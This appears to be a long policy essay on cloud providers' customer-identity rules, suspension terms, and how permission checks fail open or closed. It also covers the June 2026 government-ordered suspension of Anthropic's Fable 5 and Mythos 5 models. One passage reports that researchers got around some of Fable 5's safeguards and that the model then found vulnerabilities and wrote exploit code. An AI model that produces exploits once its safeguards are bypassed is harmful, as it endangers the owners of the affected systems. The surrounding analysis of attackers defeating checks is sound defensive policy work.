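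The proposal set no default for customers whom the provider could not identify. Each provider would have had to write down when it would refuse an account and when it would close one after its checks had failed. It would also have had to set the terms on which a customer could work in the meantime, "such as restricted permission or enhanced monitoring of the Account", and plan some redress for honest customers who failed the checks. One provider could have closed the accounts of customers who failed the checks while another kept them open under extra monitoring, and both would have complied.

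A yearly report to Commerce would have narrowed this freedom a little. Providers would have had to state how many foreign accounts had unverified owners, when each account began, and on what date they would close it if the customer remained unidentified. Each account could have stayed open until that date, which the provider would have chosen.

The harm a long grace period does depends on what the customer can use during it. Suppose a provider lets unidentified customers rent up to eight H100 chips for 30 days. By Scher and colleagues' estimate of chip speed, one such customer could perform about 2% of the 10^24 operations at which their draft treaty normally caps training. One person with fifty accounts could in theory reach the cap. Chips in separate accounts are less useful for training because they usually lack the fast links it needs, but a per-account limit still restricts one person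 less than it appears to.

Several members of Tang and Tran's working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, thought that if somebody could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the level of use that triggers scrutiny might have to be ten times lower. They thought providers would also have to compare payment details and patterns of use across accounts. They expected these measures to affect mostly lawful users, such as academics and start-ups. Other members replied that any sensible limit would still be far above ordinary research use.

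### Why a cloud provider has less time than a bank

Commerce took the structure and much of the wording of its clause from the identity rule for American banks, set out in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*. Banks, too, must have written procedures for when to refuse an account, what a customer may do during checks and when to close the account. They must also decide when to file a report of suspicious activity with the authorities, a duty that Commerce replaced with redress for customers.

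The two rules differ most in their timing. A bank has to collect a customer's details before it opens an account, but may verify them within a reasonable time afterwards. Commerce wanted cloud providers to verify foreign customers before opening their accounts. The terms for using an account during checks would therefore have mattered mainly for accounts that existed before the rule, companies that gained a new owner, and customers whose details could no longer be verified at a later review.

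The stricter timing, with identity checked before the account opens, makes sense for AI training. A bank can freeze a suspicious customer's balance, but a cloud provider that closes an account after three months can't take back a model the customer has already trained and copied out. Checking first also harms honest customers less than suspending them later, because a refused applicant has no running work or stored data to lose.

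In other ways the proposal asked for less than the bank rule. Banks must obtain an identification number, such as a taxpayer or passport number, but Commerce decided that verifying national numbers would burden providers too much. It also exempted customers from the rest of the identity rules once a provider had established that they and their owners were American. Providers had to take reasonable care with anyone who claimed to be American, but the exemption gave dishonest foreigners a reason to make that claim. The difficulty of establishing nationality came up again in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

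Some companies doubted that the rule would work, since skilled attackers can get past identity checks. Others expected foreign customers to move to providers in other countries. Commerce offered an exemption to providers with a good programme for detecting abuse, which would have let them rely more on customers' behaviour than on their identity.

### What became of the proposal

Commerce has not finalized the proposed rule, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. A March 2026 presidential notice, published on govinfo, records that a January 2025 order revoked the 2023 executive order on AI. The notice still relies on the 2021 order about cyberattacks, which covers identity checks on foreign customers. The reports on AI training and the duty to make foreign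 resellers check their own customers came from the revoked order.

In May 2025 Commerce warned in guidance that a chip supplier might need an export licence if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train a model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance also listed warning signs for suppliers to investigate before shipping. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer it when a supplier deliberately avoids the facts, so a supplier couldn't protect itself by not asking. The guidance mostly did not apply to ordinary commercial training for Chinese companies.

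Commerce went much further in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries, including China. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

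National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Scher and colleagues estimate that this many chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 15 days. The limit applies to a single data centre or several that share work, and covers computing power that a customer gets through an intermediary.

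If a data centre won't or can't give enough information about its customers, an exporter has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, advising that the supplier "is presumed" to know of a forbidden use. On either reading, the rule blocks new deliveries of chips while the information is missing.

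Data centres that were already serving restricted customers above the limit may continue for 90 days without a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That period ends on 17 February 2027, so a 90-day training run that began when the rule took effect could just finish. If Commerce has not decided on an application by then, the data centre has to stop serving those customers above the limit, even if Commerce would later have granted the licence.

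### A rule that may have applied since 2023

Sometimes a provider knows who the customer is but can't tell whether it may serve them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes Commerce's earlier advice to companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The paper calls the new rule a significant policy shift.

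Commerce now takes the position that renting such computing power to Chinese companies was already illegal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this to an October 2023 rule that barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China. The rule did not expressly cover chips that stayed abroad and were used there for a Chinese company's work, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew on the assumption that such use was allowed. On this reading, a provider could have identified every customer and still have broken the law for three years.

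The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce control remote access to restricted goods as well as their export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. At the end of July it was awaiting a Senate vote. The act would leave the countries, chips and licence conditions to later regulations, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), so it would not specify what a provider should do about a customer it can't identify.

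The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by early December, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless this Congress passes it. Negotiators have instead agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that it contains provisions to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. WilmerHale's lawyers note that Commerce had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. If a court agreed that Commerce needed it, providers could again be unsure whether they may serve these customers.

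A milder bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Such a report would leave the computation running, as the location checks on exported chips do.

### California's shutdown duty

The federal measures concern which customers a provider may serve, while SB 1047, a California bill, also dealt with the provider's ability to stop one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have applied to operators of very large clusters, on the order of 100,000 H100s, whenever a customer used enough computing power to train one of the largest models. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources the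 customer was using to train or run models.

The bill required operators to be able to shut down a customer's computation but did not specify when they had to do so. An operator could have complied without ever using this ability, even on a customer who had given a false name. This is reasonable as a first step, since a default of stopping computations works only if someone can stop them. But the requirement also covered finished models that a customer was running for its own users, and a prompt and full shutdown of those models is a harsh response to a doubt about paperwork.

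SB 1047 addressed that harm in a separate duty on model developers, who also had to be able to shut down their models. When doing so, they had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as power grids or hospitals. Cluster operators had no matching duty, although they are less likely than developers to know what a model is used for.

Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. In September 2025 he signed California's next law on the subject, SB 53, which kept neither provision and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, from December 2025, also focuses on developers' safety plans and incident reports. Commerce's November 2026 rule can force a data centre to stop serving a customer, but does so by withholding a licence.

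### Job, account, reseller or country

A cloud provider that decides to suspend access must also choose how much to cut off, from a single job to an entire country.

| What the provider suspends | What stops | Who suffers if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One job | The suspect computation | The customer, who loses work since the last checkpoint |
| The AI chips in one account | All the customer's AI work, but not its storage or ordinary servers | The customer and the users of its models |
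| A whole account | Everything the customer keeps with the provider | The customer and anyone who relies on its services |
| A reseller | Every account that the reseller has sold | Customers the provider may never have heard of |
| A country or region | Every account there | Mostly people whom nobody suspected |

Stopping one job is the least disruptive option, but it suits doubts about a computation better than doubts about a person, because an unidentified customer can start another job. The provider also needs to know which job to stop, which is difficult when the customer rents a bare machine and installs its own software. For a customer who has failed an identity check, withdrawing only the AI chips seems the best fit. It stops the work that worries the authorities and leaves the customer's records and website alone while the checks continue.

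Resellers are the hardest case. They buy capacity from a large provider and sell it on, often in countries where the provider has no office. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to act against a foreign reseller that did not check its customers properly, and to end the relationship within 30 days if they knew the reseller had not fixed the problem. Ending the relationship with a reseller that had failed to identify one of its 300 customers would also cut off the other 299, and the clause made no arrangements for them.

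Thirty days is enough for most of the reseller's customers to copy their data and move, if someone tells them. The provider may be unable to, because the reseller holds their contact details, and the reseller has little reason to tell them about its own failure. Providers could avoid most of this harm by requiring resellers to give every end customer a separate sub-account. They could then suspend only the unidentified customer, and take over the other accounts if they had to remove the reseller. Resellers may resist this for fear of losing their customers, since the provider would learn who those customers are.

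Under the proposal, action against a whole country would have been slower. Commerce could have banned or restricted accounts from a country where a significant number of people used American clouds for cyberattacks. It would first have had to consider the effect on legitimate business, and providers would have had at least 180 days after the decision to comply. The delay would have protected innocent customers by giving them time to move elsewhere, but it would also have given a developer ample time to finish a forbidden training run.

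### Eight days without email

A July 2025 dispute between Microsoft and Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, is a rare public example of a large provider cutting off a well-known customer under legal doubt. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49% of Nayara, which runs a refinery at Vadinar. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July as part of its measures against Russia. Microsoft suspended Nayara's services on 22 July, and employees lost access to Outlook email and Teams.

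Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July. It argued that it had paid for its licences in full, that Microsoft had given no notice, and that neither American nor Indian law required an American company to enforce European sanctions in India. Meanwhile, it moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the court ruled, and said it was talking to the EU about continuing service.

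Microsoft at first suspended Nayara's service because it was unclear which country's law applied, though nobody doubted who Nayara was. The case ended without a ruling, so no court has decided whether this was a false suspension.

Microsoft presumably suspended Nayara as a whole because sanctions apply to whole companies. If the EU's concern was Russian oil revenue, cutting off staff email was an indirect way to address it, and it affected every employee who used the service. An AI developer suspended in the same way would lose its training runs and its deployed models together. It could resume training from its checkpoints, if it could still reach them, but its users would have to go elsewhere, as Nayara did for its email.

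### Notice and appeal

As of 2025, the standard terms of the three largest cloud providers all allow them to suspend a customer before a dispute is resolved. Amazon Web Services may suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if it determines that the customer's use could be fraudulent, create a security risk or expose Amazon to liability. The customer still owes any fees that build up during the suspension.

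Google Cloud normally tells a customer who breaks its acceptable use rules to correct the problem, and may suspend the service if the customer does not do so within 24 hours. It can suspend the service immediately if it reasonably believes the law requires it. Google promises to lift such a suspension once the reason for it no longer applies, and to explain the reason on request unless the law forbids it.

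Under its subscription agreement for online services, Microsoft may suspend only the smallest necessary part of the service, and must give notice beforehand unless it reasonably believes it has to act immediately. A customer who has not paid gets at least 30 days' notice. If the customer has not dealt with the cause within 60 days of a suspension, Microsoft may end the subscription. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, so these terms do not show what Nayara had agreed to.

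Twenty-four hours is plenty of time to save a checkpoint, but far too little to move a deployed model and its users to another provider or to obtain company documents from a foreign registry. All three companies keep the right to skip the warning when they think the law or a security risk requires it, and that exception is likely to cover an unidentified customer who may be on a sanctions list.

None of the standard terms offers an outside review short of legal action. A suspended customer has to persuade the provider that suspended it, and that provider may be liable if it restores service wrongly but usually risks much less by waiting. This matters most for small customers, few of whom could get before a high court within a week, as Nayara did. Customers who bought through a reseller are in an even weaker position, because the provider sends its notice to the reseller.

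## Two internet permission checks that failed: Google Cloud and web certificates

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud rejected requests from customers around the world for up to three hours because the program that checks permission had crashed, not because anyone at Google had decided to suspend them. For years, web browsers had the opposite problem. If they got no answer when they checked whether a website's certificate was still valid, they treated it as valid. Neither check was designed to govern AI, but both served enormous numbers of people, so unlike for licensed chips, there is already a record of how they failed.

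### Blank fields in a quota policy

Before a Google Cloud service acts on a request, such as to start a machine or read a stored file, a program called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and is within its quota, the limit on how much of a service it may use. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, traces the outage to code that Google added on 29 May for extra quota checks.

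Google released the new code one region at a time so that any fault would appear in one place first. But the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the release. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update added a quota policy with blank fields. Google copies such policies to all regions within seconds because quotas apply worldwide. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, hit an error that the code did not handle, and kept crashing when it restarted.

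Engineers began working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code came with an off switch that let Service Control skip the faulty check. The switch was ready after about 25 minutes and had reached every region after 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, the restarting programs all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it. Google had to slow the restarts, and the region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

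Programs can avoid such a rush by waiting a random, increasing amount of time before each new attempt. Service Control did not do this. A licensing service for chips would need the same precaution.

Service Control failed closed by accident. Google's report mentions no decision to refuse customers whenever the checks were down. The program had crashed and couldn't approve requests, so they came back with a "service unavailable" error. This error indicated a fault rather than a suspension, but customers had little other information for about an hour, because the outage also took down Google's public status page and some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud.

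### Running machines and new requests

According to Google's preliminary report, preserved in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), machines and data streams already running were not affected. New requests failed across dozens of products, including file storage, the system that manages customers' access rights, Gmail and the interface to Google's Gemini models. GitLab, which stores and tests other people's software, lost its website-hosting service completely because the service reads files from Google's storage. It also had trouble creating the machines that run its customers' tests, according to GitLab's *Incident Review*.

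A running machine is safe in such an outage only until it needs to make a new request. BTW Media's *One policy every region* points out that many recovery plans depend on the requests that fail, such as creating machines in a second region. A company training a model on machines it had already rented could presumably have kept going, but if it saved its checkpoints to Google's storage service, some of them might have failed to save. It also could not have counted on replacements for broken machines.

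The outage affected deployed models more, because every question to them is a new request. The service Google's customers use to answer their own users with models was the last product to recover fully, at 18:18, about seven and a half hours after the outage began.

### Cloudflare's choices on the same day

Cloudflare also had an outage that day, which lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes. Many of its products read their settings from a common store that ran partly on another company's cloud. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, do not name that company, but SiliconANGLE's *Identity and access management failure in Google Cloud* (2025) links Cloudflare's outage to Google's.

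Unlike Google, Cloudflare had decided beforehand what several of its checks would do if they failed. Its Access product, which businesses use to control who can log in to their internal systems, is designed to fail closed if it can't look up the rules or the user's identity, so every login that depended on identity failed. Its Gateway product, which filters a business's internet traffic, also failed closed so that nobody could bypass the customer's rules.

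Cloudflare's engineers chose to let visitors through Turnstile, a test that separates people from bots, by switching off some of the calls that confirm a visitor has passed. Bots still couldn't pass the test, but an attacker with a token, the proof of an earlier pass, might have been able to use it more than once.

Some Gateway users still had valid tokens from before the outage and noticed nothing. Those who needed a new session or token could not get one. Cloudflare's software for employees' devices has an emergency override that disconnects the devices from its network, but the override relied on the same store and failed too. Anyone who builds an override into a compute control should check that it works while the control's systems are down.

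### Quotas, bills and identities

After the outage, Google promised to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open.

Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting* already recommends that companies building services on the same system accept every request if the quota check is unavailable, because most customers are nowhere near their limits. Google occasionally returns false errors so that nobody's software comes to depend on the check. The advice didn't help on 12 June, apparently because the quota code crashed the whole program, including the part that checks permission.

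BTW Media argues that a provider can let quota checks fail open and settle the usage afterwards, but that letting everyone past an authorisation check could do more damage than the outage. Billing can be treated like quotas, because the provider can send invoices a day late. But if a stranger reads hospital files during an outage, the provider can't undo the disclosure.

Google's system lets a service treat the checks differently by showing which one failed. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, lists one code in the response to a permission check for a customer whose billing is disabled and another for a billing server that cannot be reached. A service can therefore refuse a customer whose billing is disabled but serve one whose billing cannot be checked. If Service Control itself is unreachable, each service can choose whether to fail open or fail closed, according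 to Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting*.

Google also recommends a grace period for permission checks. A service should normally reuse an answer for 60 seconds, and for "much longer" if the server returns errors, though Google gives no maximum. Regular customers can then keep working through an outage, but a new customer has no earlier answer to reuse. The drawback is that a customer whose access ended just before the outage may keep it until the server recovers.

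Some quotas restrict access as well as share out capacity. Suppose a cloud provider limits unidentified customers to eight chips, using a quota check that fails open. During an outage of 2 hours and 40 minutes, one of them rents 1,000 H100s. Over the whole outage, those chips would perform about 1% of the 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty normally allows. The violation stays small only if somebody stops the job when the check comes back. A provider that checks quotas only when a customer requests machines would leave the 1,000 chips running.

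Google's Gemini models had a similar outage later, on 27 February 2026. A faulty configuration change reduced the capacity of the safety filter behind all of them, and many requests failed for 1 hour and 58 minutes. Google Cloud promised stricter checks on such changes and better alerts, but it did not promise to make the filter fail open. That seems right, because if the filter failed open, people seeking harmful answers could take advantage of outages, and some would try to cause them.

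### When the thief can block the check

A website proves its identity with a certificate, a statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to, for example, a particular bank. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate, and browsers accept it until it expires. Anyone who steals the key can pose as the bank, so the authority can revoke the certificate early. For years, browsers checked for revocation mostly through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the browser queries the authority's server and gets a signed reply.

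When a certificate check gets no reply, a browser can reject the certificate (fail closed) or accept it (fail open). Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, called these options "hard-fail" and "soft-fail" on his blog, ImperialViolet (2014), and wrote that everyone used soft-fail.

Langley had explained why a certificate check is nearly useless if the browser ignores failures (ImperialViolet, 2012). To pose as a bank, a thief has to get between the customer and the bank, for example by running the Wi-Fi in a café. From there, the thief can also block the customer's messages to the certificate authority. The browser gets no reply, ignores the failure and opens the false site. Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Although the check worked 99% of the time, the thief could make it fail during an attack.

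Langley also considered thieves who are less able to block the check. A thief on the internet's backbone might see the traffic to the bank but not the check, which can take another route. That thief could interfere with internet routing or the domain name system to capture the check too. A thief close to the bank's servers usually can't block the customer's check, so the check would work. But authorities commonly verify that an applicant controls a website by contacting it, and a thief who intercepts the bank's traffic can pass that test. The thief could then collect certificates from many authorities and switch to another each time one is revoked.

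GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* objects that some attackers can't block the check, so a check that fails open still stops them. Langley (2012) had already answered a similar objection on a mailing list, in *State of SSL-brokenness*, where he found it hard to imagine an attacker who could intercept the traffic to a site but not the check. GRC is surely right that such attackers exist. The dispute is over whether stopping them is worth a delay for everyone else. Langley put that delay at about 0.3 seconds for a typical successful check and nearly a second on average. In 2012, Google stopped making these checks in Chrome for most certificates.

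In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a software flaw that let outsiders read private keys from the memory of many web servers. Website owners replaced their certificates and revoked the old ones. But Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* warned that a thief who used an old certificate to intercept traffic could probably also block the browser's check for whether it had been revoked.

Failing open worked for Google's quotas because customers who exceed them can't normally make the check fail. If they could, for instance by flooding it with requests, the limit would disappear just when the service needed it. The owner of an AI chip can block a check even more easily than the thief in the café, because the owner always controls the chip's network connection.

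### The price of strict checking

If browsers had failed closed, each certificate authority's server would have become a single point of failure for all the websites that use its certificates. heise online's *Schedule published* describes these servers as notoriously overloaded and unstable. An attacker could have taken thousands of shops and banks offline by flooding one such server, without attacking the sites' own servers. Hotel guests would also have had trouble logging in to Wi-Fi, since hotel networks often block everything until the guest has logged in, including the check on the login page's certificate.

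Browser makers also had a commercial reason to avoid strict checking. Dark Reading's *Solving The SSL Certificate-Revocation Checking Shortfall* reports a fear that users of the first strict browser would switch to a more lenient one. Most failed checks would have been harmless, and users would have blamed the browser. A chip maker that adopted strict licences before its competitors could lose customers in the same way.

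Strict checking would not have stopped every thief either. A signed reply is typically valid for a few days, so a thief who saved one from before the revocation could keep presenting it until it expired.

Websites could opt in to strict checking. With a method called stapling, the website fetches the signed reply itself and attaches it to the certificate, so the visitor's browser doesn't have to contact the authority. A website could also request a "Must-Staple" mark, which tells browsers to reject the certificate if the reply is missing. Few websites used this option. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, reported in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that "a very small percentage" of its subscribers requested the mark. The hosting company WordPress VIP reported in *Ending OCSP Stapling Support* (2025) that it found no active customers using it.

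### A server that was slow instead of silent

Failing open can cause trouble even without an attacker. When someone opens an app, a Mac may check online whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. On 12 November 2020, as Apple released a new version of its operating system, the server that handles these checks became extremely slow, and apps took a very long time to open or appeared to hang.

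Apple had designed the check to fail open, so Macs with no internet connection opened apps normally, and some users fixed the problem by disconnecting. But a connected Mac could still reach the server, so it kept waiting for a reply. A check that fails open therefore also needs a time limit, after which the device treats a slow reply as no reply. A short limit reduces the disruption from accidental slowdowns, but it also makes the check easier to defeat, since an attacker only has to slow the server a little. Apple later promised better protection against server failures.

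### Lists that arrive before the attack

Browser makers found it better to store revocation information on the user's own device. Google compiles a list of important revocations daily and sends it out with Chrome's automatic updates, as Langley explains in another post on ImperialViolet (2014). The browser checks certificates against its own copy, which takes almost no time and reveals nothing to the authority about the user's visits. Firefox's later system, CRLite, compresses the list so well that it can cover practically all revocations instead of only a selection.

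The browser downloaded the list at home yesterday, so if the thief in the café blocks today's update, the list is only a day older. To hide a revocation, the thief would have to have started blocking updates before the authority announced it. The method still fails open eventually, because a browser that gets no updates for a month will accept certificates revoked during that month. But a thief now has to keep blocking updates for weeks instead of seconds.

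Let's Encrypt stopped putting the address of its OCSP server into certificates on 7 May 2025 and switched the server off on 6 August, 91 days later. Its certificates last 90 days, so by then every certificate with the old address had expired. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, since the server's operator could see which websites a visitor was opening. The parent organisation, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), told those still relying on the service that most software would keep working without it. ISRG's *Replacing OCSP with CRLs* explains that most such software fails open, which is why one of the largest certificate authorities could permanently turn off a security check and expect very little to break.

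### Certificates that expire in weeks

The other remedy is to make certificates expire sooner, so that a stolen one stops working even if browsers have no record of the theft. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers that agrees on common rules, voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47. The limit has been 200 days since March 2026. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days.

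If websites renew their certificates when a third of the lifetime is left, a certificate stolen at a random moment stays valid for between a third and all of its lifetime, or two thirds on average. An outage at the certificate authority harms no website until it has lasted a third of a certificate's lifetime.

| Longest lifetime | When it applies | Average time left on a stolen certificate | Longest outage at the authority that takes no website offline |
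|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | Until March 2026 | 265 days | 133 days |
| 200 days | From March 2026 | 133 days | 67 days |
| 100 days | From March 2027 | 67 days | 33 days |
| 47 days | From March 2029 | 31 days | 16 days |
| About 6 days | Optional, from Let's Encrypt | 4 days | 2 days |

At every certificate lifetime in the table, websites would keep working through an outage like Google's without anyone noticing, because the browser no longer needs a reply from the certificate authority on each visit and the website can request its next certificate weeks before it needs one. Under strict online checking, the same outage could have blocked visits to every website using that authority's certificates within minutes.

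Expiry also removes the advantage that the thief gains under OCSP when messages don't get through. Once the certificate expires, the thief needs a new one from the authority, and blocking traffic won't produce it. Petrie's licences work on the same principle and involve the same compromise over how long they should last.

Short certificate lifetimes give only limited protection. Four days is enough time to collect passwords from a fake banking site, so a short lifetime does little to stop a thief who acts quickly. As Langley pointed out, a thief who can intercept the bank's own traffic can also keep getting new certificates until someone ends the interception.

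Frequent renewal also creates more chances for an honest website to go offline by mistake. An owner who renews with a third of the certificate's lifetime left does so about every nine months with a 398-day certificate, and about once a month with a 47-day one. Few owners will want to do that by hand, so software will have to. If the software fails and nobody notices, browsers will start warning visitors away from the site. Under the old limit, the owner had more than four months to notice the fault, and from 2029 it will be about 16 days.

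## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, to keep its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals unless it had a licence. Anthropic had no way to check which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone. Google Cloud and web browsers did have checks, which failed because a server crashed or did not reply. Most Claude users got the two models back after 18 days.

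The order covered access to models, and Anthropic could still use its chips for other work. But every question to a model runs on a provider's machines, and a rule about who may rent chips can depend on the same facts about the user as a rule about who may use a model.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look harmful. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

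Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised his concerns with senior officials on Thursday, according to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

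Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models that evening.

| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The general public | Selected security partners |
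| 12 June | Commerce required a licence for foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted a list of institutions from the rule on Mythos 5 | No customers | More than 100 US institutions, once Anthropic reconnected them |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both models | No customers until the next day | The same institutions |
| 1 July | Anthropic began restoring general access | The general public | US organisations, with other partners to follow |

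### A letter to one company

The letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered an engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's own office.

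Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Commerce uses it to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement applies at once (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A general rule can take months of drafting and public comment. According to Just Security, Commerce had used these letters fairly often to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. A chip maker can comply the same day by holding back its shipments to China, but to comply, Anthropic would have had to sort its users on every request.

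Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The first, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, that Commerce had never used this power before. The second lets Commerce require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. This was an odd basis for the order because the order also covered Canadians.

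It was also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the department's website. For foreigners inside the United States, the letter relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a chat with a model releases any technology, since the user never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

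The government could argue that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to enough questions. The Harvard essay responds that export law already excludes compiled programs from its deemed-export rule, although a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit the law best. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling the weights alone would have affected only the company's foreign staff.

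### From a partial ban to a total stop

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Americans could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, so for them the shutdown was a false suspension, which Anthropic chose knowingly.

Anthropic had strong legal reasons to do so. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking the order, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to the R Street Institute, a cloud service usually knows a user's email address, internet address and answers to a registration form that does not ask for nationality. Users can easily disguise their location, and even a perfect location check would have missed the foreign engineer in San Francisco. The letter explained how to apply for a licence but took effect before Anthropic could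 get one.

Suppose a service has 200 million users, half of them foreign, and its provider finds a check overnight that recognises 99.9% of the foreigners but wrongly turns away 1% of the Americans. The check would lock out a million Americans by mistake, compared with 100 million in a total shutdown. But the provider would also serve 100,000 foreigners without a licence and be liable for doing so. Because the provider pays the penalty for missed violations, while much of the harm from false suspensions falls on its customers, it will probably suspend everyone even when an imperfect check would do far less damage overall.

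The suspension was fairly narrow, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon told its cloud customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to the two models for all users in all regions, and that customers could keep using the others. Customers could therefore switch to a weaker model from the same supplier, whereas Nayara's staff had to wait while the company moved its email elsewhere.

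The second letter, on 26 June, allowed Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could now check whether a customer was permitted, because it needed to know only whether the account belonged to a listed organisation, which it could establish from its contracts. The odd result was that listed organisations could use Mythos 5 while the public was still waiting for Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

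A rule on rented chips that depended on nationality would have the same problem. A cloud provider can verify that a customer is a company in California with American owners and still not know who on its staff starts a job. Commerce's proposed 2024 identity rule would have counted that company as American, but under the June order a Canadian developer there needed a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that many requests come from internal tools and automated agents, with no person logging in to the AI service. The provider then sees only that the request came from the customer's software.

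Chips that report their location would not help either. Better identity checks could help if providers made them before an order arrived. But providers would have to collect passports or similar documents from a huge number of people in case a government issued an order. That would reduce privacy, and providers would lose customers who declined.

### What the shutdown cost

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had the least warning. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that Amazon's and Microsoft's AI platforms and GitHub's coding assistant all lost the model at once. Sessions already running began to fail, and new requests fell back to another model. An automatic fallback keeps a service working, but the customer may not notice that the model has changed.

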